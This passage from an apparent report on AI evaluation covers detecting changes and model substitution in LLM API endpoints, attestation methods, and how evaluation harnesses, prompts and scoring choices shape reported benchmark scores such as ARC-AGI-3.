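The factor of 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a model that starts at 90%, the formula gives:

| Chance of a correct answer on the second date | Runs needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 60 |
| 80% | About 200 |
| 85% | About 680 |
| 88% | About 3,800 |

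A whole benchmark needs fewer repeats, because each run contains many questions. Suppose a model taking a 500-question test always gets 400 questions right, always gets 50 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 50. Its average score is 85%. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so a one-point drop is weak evidence that the model has changed. With eight runs on each date, or 4,000 requests per date, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of one point.

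As with response times, runs made close together may not be independent, so it is better to spread the eight over several days.

Chen and colleagues did something similar for one task, an opinion survey of 1,506 questions. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed. That is about 400 answers, compared with the roughly 105 that chance would account for at the higher rerun rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticizes this study and others like it for not stating the smallest change they could have detected.

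In the code results, the fall from 26 accepted programs to 5 out of 50 is about five standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. The rise from 26 to 35 after Chen and colleagues removed the formatting is only about 1.9 standard errors, so it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming.

Comparing the answers one by one also helps, because changes that cancel out don't show up in a score. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell by only about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

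Repeated runs can show that an API's results have changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the cause was the model, the surrounding system or a fault. Statistical tests that compare the endpoint with a known copy of the model can help narrow down the cause.

The variation matters for some uses even if the service never changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published on 24 November, measures how consistently models get easy questions right. It has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. The five best of the 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and across each group.

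OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. The score counts groups of prompts, and Kelly and colleagues built each group around a prompt that at least one of five older models had got wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that even the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. Models would probably do better on easy questions not chosen this way.

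Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct answers, not the stability of the service. An outsider testing a closed model cannot fully separate the two. In August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to misconfigured servers. If that had happened to one request in a group and the answer had come back wrong, it would have counted as the model's mistake on the exam.

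## How can an outsider check that an endpoint serves the model it names?

Repeated tests can reveal that an endpoint has changed, but an endpoint can also serve the wrong model from its first day. A company that hosts an open-weight model can save money by quantizing the weights or substituting a smaller model. It can also misconfigure the right model. In each case the customer sees the expected name and fluent text.

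The obvious checks don't work well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them. When asked what they were, models usually gave only a family name and a developer, and they answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores barely changed with precision. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% with eight-bit weights. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero would fail honest providers too, because across 100 prompts the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

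### Comparing two sets of answers

A better approach is to compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a reference deployment, a copy of the model that the auditor runs under known settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. For their main task, Gao and colleagues used short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue them.
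2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1.
3. Measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Add the average similarity among the reference's answers to the average among the endpoint's answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is the distance.
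5. Put all the answers in one pool, divide them at random into two sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random distances are as large as the real one, flag the endpoint.

Suppose the answers are one token long. The reference returns "red" and "blue" equally often, and the endpoint always returns "red". Two reference answers match half the time, two endpoint answers always match, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer half the time. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the endpoint also returned "red" and "blue" equally often, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the last step is needed.

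The power of a test is its chance of flagging an endpoint that differs from the model it names. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but it told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, and a provider might make that kind of swap to cut costs.

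In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as faithful and flagged 11 endpoints. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication.

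Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but this does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The endpoint's answers to the same prompt were unusually similar, which could also happen if it ran the right weights at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested.

A large distance can also have a trivial cause. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Gao's test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

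Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that is less sensitive to formatting. The auditor sends each of 100 different prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy. Using the local copy's token probabilities, the auditor scores every answer by how unusual its wording is, then notes where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. A provider would have trouble recognizing the audit, because the prompts can be ordinary user questions and the endpoint receives each one only once.

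Both tests often miss the substitution when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit version, Gao's test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag an honest one. Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power, or how often it detects a substitution, and averaged it over all shares of substituted requests, from none to all. For four-bit versions of three small models, their own test averaged 39–64% and Gao's 21–63%. For eight-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 16%.

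### Cheap monitoring

An auditor who wants to catch changes has to keep testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Gao's test every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The paper's own method costs 14 cents a year. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the service returns for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests.

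Probability tracking is also more sensitive, because almost any change to a model's weights slightly shifts the probabilities it tracks. In tests on altered open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. The study measured overall accuracy as the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probability tracking reached 0.92 and Gao's test reached 0.67.

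Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which is good evidence that those models stayed the same. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes, though. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the two that replied, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

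The method works only if the service returns token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

Some of the same researchers later found a way to do without the probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the two scores are equal, each token comes up half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. Near temperature zero, a tiny change to the model turns a mixture of two answers into a single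 answer.

To find such prompts, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked for 78% of 131 endpoints. Each check then needs only three answers to each of five prompts. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for a version of Gao's test with similar accuracy.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who had not read the changelog could have been using the new model under the old name without knowing it.

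The method failed on two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token the model produced. It could also fail on closed models whose providers hide the reasoning, unless customers can turn reasoning off.

### Identifying a substitute

A customer who detects a change may also want to know which model is answering and how often. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method called IRIS that prompts an endpoint for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in a different way. IRIS trains a classifier on answers from known models, then counts how many of an endpoint's answers would be unusual for the model it names.

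Suppose 2% of the named model's answers look unusual in this sense and 80% of the substitute's do. If 25.4% of the endpoint's answers look unusual, the estimated share of substituted requests is (25.4 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 30%.

Researchers tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time with 80 requests and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of models, many of them closely related, because they were too hard to tell apart. If the substitute is not among the known models, IRIS can still flag the endpoint, but it can only give a minimum for the share of answers that came from the substitute.

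They also compared the same open-weight model across several providers and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A test this sensitive will flag almost every provider, and the customer still has to find out whether a flagged difference affects the quality of the answers.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis's Endpoint Accuracy Index compares endpoints with reference deployments that use the developers' official weights at the recommended precision. Version 1.1, published on 9 November 2026, covers 103 endpoints for six open-weight models.

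The index combines three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard scientific questions, and 25 questions that require recalling information from about 100,000 tokens of text. Artificial Analysis runs each test between three times (tool calling) and 25 times (recall). It expresses each score as a percentage of the reference's score and averages the three percentages. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole 95% confidence interval is below 100%.

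| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |
| Total | 103 | 24 | 67.2–104.2 |

If every endpoint matched its reference, two or three of the 103 would still count as below it by chance, so most of the 24 shortfalls are probably real. The index can also miss small losses, because its confidence intervals average about ±4 points. An endpoint that had lost 3% of its accuracy would often count as in line with its reference.

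Artificial Analysis traced most of the shortfalls to four causes:

- Output caps: some endpoints cut the model off before it finishes reasoning. One GLM-5.3 endpoint with a limit of 16,384 tokens scored 7.6% on the scientific questions, against 63.6% for the reference. That alone would lower its index score by 29 points.
- Less reasoning: two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same settings. They scored about 48% on the scientific questions, against 55% for the reference.
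- Tool-call errors: two Muse Spark Open endpoints turned text such as booking IDs into numbers, which made many tasks fail. They scored about 50% on tool calling, against 59%.
- Timeouts and broken connections: some services stopped before the model had finished, which removed the longest answers.

On another GLM-5.3 endpoint, the model often got stuck repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. One endpoint scored below its reference on two tests, and Artificial Analysis could not see why.

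Quantization, the focus of most of the substitution studies, did little harm to performance here. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with four-bit weights were in line with the eight-bit reference, at 97.2 to 104.2. A four-bit Muse Spark Open endpoint also matched its 16-bit reference, and Artificial Analysis reports similar results for four-bit versions of GLM-5.3. These results are weaker evidence about carelessly quantized models or about tasks unlike the three tested here.

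The cheaper tests would not detect an output cap of 16,384 tokens because they use much shorter outputs. Gao and colleagues compared answers of at most 250 tokens, and the monitoring methods examine only a single token or word. For a customer with long tasks, a benchmark that uses long answers is worth its higher cost.

### Closed models have no public reference

All of the index's references require the official weights. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is the developer's own API, which an auditor can use to check resellers.

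In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether "shadow APIs" serve the models they name. These are unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models, six of them closed, at each of three services, which gave 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting.

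Fingerprinting matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one they named. At two of the services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same company as the named one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, so cost-cutting probably doesn't explain them. The fingerprinting may have mistaken one model for a similar one from the same company, or the service may have moved customers to another version.

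In a trial on six endpoints whose models were known, fingerprinting wrongly flagged endpoints serving the named model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. Gao's test had a similar false-alarm rate but missed substitutes 19% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by chance on average, but the trial covered only three of the eight models, so the rate may differ for the other five.

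An endpoint can pass a fingerprinting test and still give very different results from the model developer's own API. Fingerprinting correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but on a set of medical exam questions the model scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. A researcher who relied on the fingerprint would have published badly wrong results for Gemini.

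The developer's API is also an imperfect reference, because it can have faults of its own, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

An auditor also cannot use the API to check whether the developer itself serves the model it names. Monitoring can show that the model changed after the first measurement, and comparing services can show that a reseller's version differs from the developer's. Neither method would detect a developer that published benchmark scores for a full-precision model but sold a quantized one from the first day, because the API would stay consistent and an honest reseller would match it. An outsider could rerun the benchmarks and find lower scores, but different prompts or settings could explain the gap just as well.

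A provider determined to cheat is even harder to catch. Cai and colleagues point out that it could recognize likely audits and send only those to the genuine model. For example, an hourly request consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot.

### What attestation could add

Attestation is evidence from the provider, which others can check, of what its machines ran. The simplest version has the provider share the random numbers it used. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the way most software picks a token:

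chosen token = the token with the highest value of (score + temperature × random number)

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who has the seed and the weights can work out which token the model should have chosen at every step. In experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties where rounding could change the choice. Any larger disagreement is suspicious. In tests on open-weight models, 300 tokens were enough to detect four-bit quantization almost perfectly. Gao's test uses up to 12,500 tokens from the endpoint.

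At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, so anyone can run this check on a hosted open-weight model without the provider's help. For a closed model, the auditor would need confidential access to the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and can keep the weights secret, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove, on top of about 23 days of preparatory computation.

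A trusted execution environment is much faster. This is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The chip calculates and signs a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software or weights changes. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

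A developer could publish a hash of each snapshot of a closed model without revealing the weights. Customers could then check that the weights had not changed between March and June, and that a reseller was using the same ones. If an independent evaluator had tested the model with that hash, customers would also know that the results applied to the version they were buying. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and output limits, or the provider could change those unnoticed. The provider would have to sign each reply too, because otherwise it could attest one machine and send some of the traffic to another.

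The main obstacle, according to Cai and colleagues, is getting providers to adopt it. Providers need suitable chips, and outsiders have to be able to inspect the serving software, since a hash of secret code only shows that the code has not changed. Companies that treat their serving software as a competitive advantage may refuse. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

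## How much of a reported accuracy score belongs to the model?

A model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software the evaluator puts around the model, even if the endpoint serves exactly the model it names. The harness supplies the prompts and tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026, a different harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same puzzles.

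The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level, so it is not the share of games won.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. ARC Prize tests closed models on the semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the providers' servers.

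ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
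| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets each model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features a provider designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

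The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" means that the model produces no hidden reasoning, the harness had no reasoning to keep, and the gain must have come from something else, such as the handling of long conversations.

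ARC Prize ran each combination once, and its testing policy rules out averaging scores across runs, so it is hard to know how much of the variation in the table is chance. The Standard score at low effort is half the score with no reasoning, which could be chance or a real property of the model. The six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, and the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the best of them. Repeating the tests would have been expensive, because the 12 runs cost about $359,000 in total and each exceeded the policy's limit of $10,000 per run.

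The harness also changed Astra's speed. ARC Prize compared 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. That speedup is larger than halving the tokens would normally produce, possibly because output tokens, which take much longer to process than input tokens, fell by more than half. The comparison leaves out every game that Astra failed in the Standard harness, so the difference over the whole benchmark could be larger or smaller.

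### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company reviewed Sol's attempts and traced much of its confusion to the official harness.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. For example, if Sol worked out on move 30 that pushing a block onto a switch would open a door, and planned to fetch a key from the next room, it would see on move 31 that it had pushed the block, but it might have to work out the plan again. With retained reasoning, which keeps this thinking in the conversation, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

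The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Compaction summarizes older messages instead, so a rule the model discovered hundreds of moves ago can remain in the summary.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI was testing its own model on public games, but ARC Prize's results for Astra on the semi-private games point the same way.

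Other companies' models also do much better with more elaborate harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model an official score of 30.2%, tested at only one effort level because time was short. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. Strands Agents presumably used the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness, so its score is weaker evidence than a score on unseen games.

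### A common interface or the model's own?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare providers on equal terms. The harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to succeed under these conditions.

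OpenAI argues that its models should be tested as people use them. It trains them with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. A test harness that discards this reasoning measures the model's performance under a handicap that those products don't impose.

It is doubtful that any interface can be neutral between models whose developers trained them to work in different ways.

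ARC Prize's own setup drew this complaint in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's API already offered.

More recent results suggest that the Standard harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the Provider Adapter harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra from 70.3% to 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%, which shrank the gap between them from 20.5 points to 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% in either harness.

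These figures support OpenAI's objection, but they also show why ARC Prize still needs the Standard harness. A benchmark is little help in comparing models when several of them score close to 100%.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general API settings available to all users. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels.

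That policy seems right. Someone choosing a model for long tasks will learn more from the Provider Adapter score, because they can use the same features. The Standard score is more useful for comparing providers, as long as readers remember that it measures how each model performs with that interface.

### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed Astra's score of 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's harness and two changed settings. The other two models' scores came from the Standard harness.

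Many news stories repeated the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did so without mentioning the harness. Arranging the scores by harness makes the problem easier to see:

| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

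The advertised gain of 92 points compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, so both the model and the harness change. Within a single column, where the harness stays the same, the gain from Sol to Astra is 55 or 62 points. The new model therefore accounts for roughly 60–67% of the advertised improvement, and the change of harness for the rest.

The split is approximate because Sol's 38.3% comes from different games. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, yet in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Either way, Astra is far better than Sol at these games.

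The July claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5 was less well supported. It compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness to Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that ARC Prize does not consider public scores a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games.

### Prompts, scoring and provider faults

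Few benchmarks are as sensitive to the harness as ARC-AGI-3, but every evaluator has to make choices that can affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes these choices and measures some of their effects, mostly on models from 2025.

Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI looked at four widely used programs for running it and found that each used a different prompt and that default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with the open-weight model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This spread may well have been chance, since repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

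Scores on tasks that require tools and many steps are more sensitive to the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, then a popular test of fixing software bugs, switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

| What changed | Model or developer | Benchmark | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss | GPQA-Diamond | 74–80%, possibly chance |
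| Harness | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| API | OpenAI's report | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| API | MiniMax's report | tau-bench | 23 points |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | ARC-AGI-3 | 36 points |

The API results compare each company's preferred interface with Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format that most providers support. Evaluators like the older format because it lets one program test almost every model. But some features, including the retained reasoning in OpenAI's experiment, may be missing from that format or harder to use in it.

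A small difference in instructions can matter when models' scores are close. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to software projects, OpenAI gave Astra a message asking for clean code that maintainers could merge, with advice on avoiding unnecessary test files. OpenAI said the message was similar to one in Codex and not optimized for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, against 53.4% for Opus 5 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. If the message raised Astra's score by even one point, Astra would have been more than a point behind both models without it.

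Evaluators also have to decide how to score unanswered tasks. In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and the model returned answers to only 11 of 120 tasks. Two of those answers were correct, giving a score of 18%, or 1.7% if the missing answers are counted as wrong. ARC Prize warned people not to report the 18% because the answered tasks were unrepresentative. It now marks missing tasks as incorrect, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

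Epoch AI usually reruns failed requests until the errors are gone, so its scores estimate what the model can do. For its comparison of providers, however, it retried each request up to three times and then counted any remaining failure as a wrong answer. Those scores estimate what a customer would get, and some hosts of open-weight models lost many points because they rejected too many requests.

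Other faults are harder to notice. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting when requests for gpt-oss came through OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who didn't check the setting could have concluded that extra reasoning did not help.

The scoring software can introduce errors too. For multiple-choice tests, it usually searches the output for a letter in a particular format, and it may miss a correct answer written another way. Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or play a customer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can considerably affect the score.

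### Company scores and independent scores

A company and an outside tester can get different results without either making a mistake, because running a test involves so many choices. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version the following April and got about 10%.

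Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems (180, compared with 290 in Epoch AI's test). The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December. The problems were hard for the models of the time, but OpenAI now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's most difficult tier.

Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent results, so company scores are not always inflated. The test is simple to run, which leaves less room for differences in the harness.

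The figures a company reports can change after publication. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five measurements had changed, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. This could explain the change in the hallucination rate, where two points are enough to halve the score. It less convincingly explains a ten-point drop in a competitor's result. A reasoning level that customers could not buy raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%.

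TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the term "benchmaxxing" for a company rerunning tests under different conditions until its score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more charitable, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test setup are still changing. He suggested that companies explain any revision to a published score. Such explanations would help readers distinguish a correction from a search for a better score.

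Independent testers can also disagree. At Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index put Astra first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's uneven results explain part of the disagreement. It set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so an index that gives more weight to mathematics will favour Astra.

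Independent testing lets one organization apply the same rules to every company and publish them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions, repeats, scoring method and weight for each of the nine tests in version 5.0 of its index. Private tests account for 60% of the total, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. One weakness is that AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks that makes up 15% of the score, runs only once per model.

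### Ranking models or services

Some researchers object that accuracy rankings favour closed services over open-weight models. A closed service can send difficult questions to a stronger model, or generate several answers and pick one, without telling anyone. An evaluator may then compare the result with a single answer from an open-weight model.

A closed service could score well above its model's accuracy on a single try. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, taking the majority answer from five independent tries raises accuracy to 84%. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. An outsider who saw only the final answer would still credit the full score to the model alone. We don't know how often closed services combine answers this way.

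Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* made the related complaint in 2024 that closed developers tested their own models with prompts and settings they did not fully disclose, while open-weight models often scored lower because evaluators used generic settings that didn't match how the models had been trained. Poor hosting can lower open-weight models' scores further. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the more established Qwen3. A ranking from the week of a model's release may therefore place it too low because of hosting errors.

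The usual reply is that people buy services, not weights. If a provider combines three models behind one endpoint and the answers improve, its customers benefit, so a ranking meant for them should count the improvement. This argument is persuasive for buyers, especially when the ranking includes price and response time. Five tries take about five times as much computation as one, and customers will often see some of the difference in a higher bill or a longer wait. But if the provider absorbs the extra cost, testers such as ARC Prize will miss it because they calculate costs from retail prices.

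The reply doesn't justify using the same ranking to judge which company trains better models or how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone making those judgments would need to give the open-weight models comparable help.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition shows how much such help can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on one Nvidia chip without internet access. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, even though Frieder had removed parts of the Qwen model and quantized much of the rest to three bits.

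Frieder's system tests ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, which the model can still read once its earlier conversation is gone. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. The score shows that a closed model's lead over an open-weight one can disappear when only the open-weight model gets a harness built for the task. It doesn't show that Qwen is a better model than Astra, because the harness and the test conditions were different.

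Buyers need to check that a ranking covers the service they plan to use. In a footnote to its results for Astra, OpenAI said "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. The version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations was slightly different.

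## What does undisclosed training data do to a test score?

A model can score well on a test because it was trained on the questions. Many benchmarks are on the web, often with answers, so they can easily end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination.

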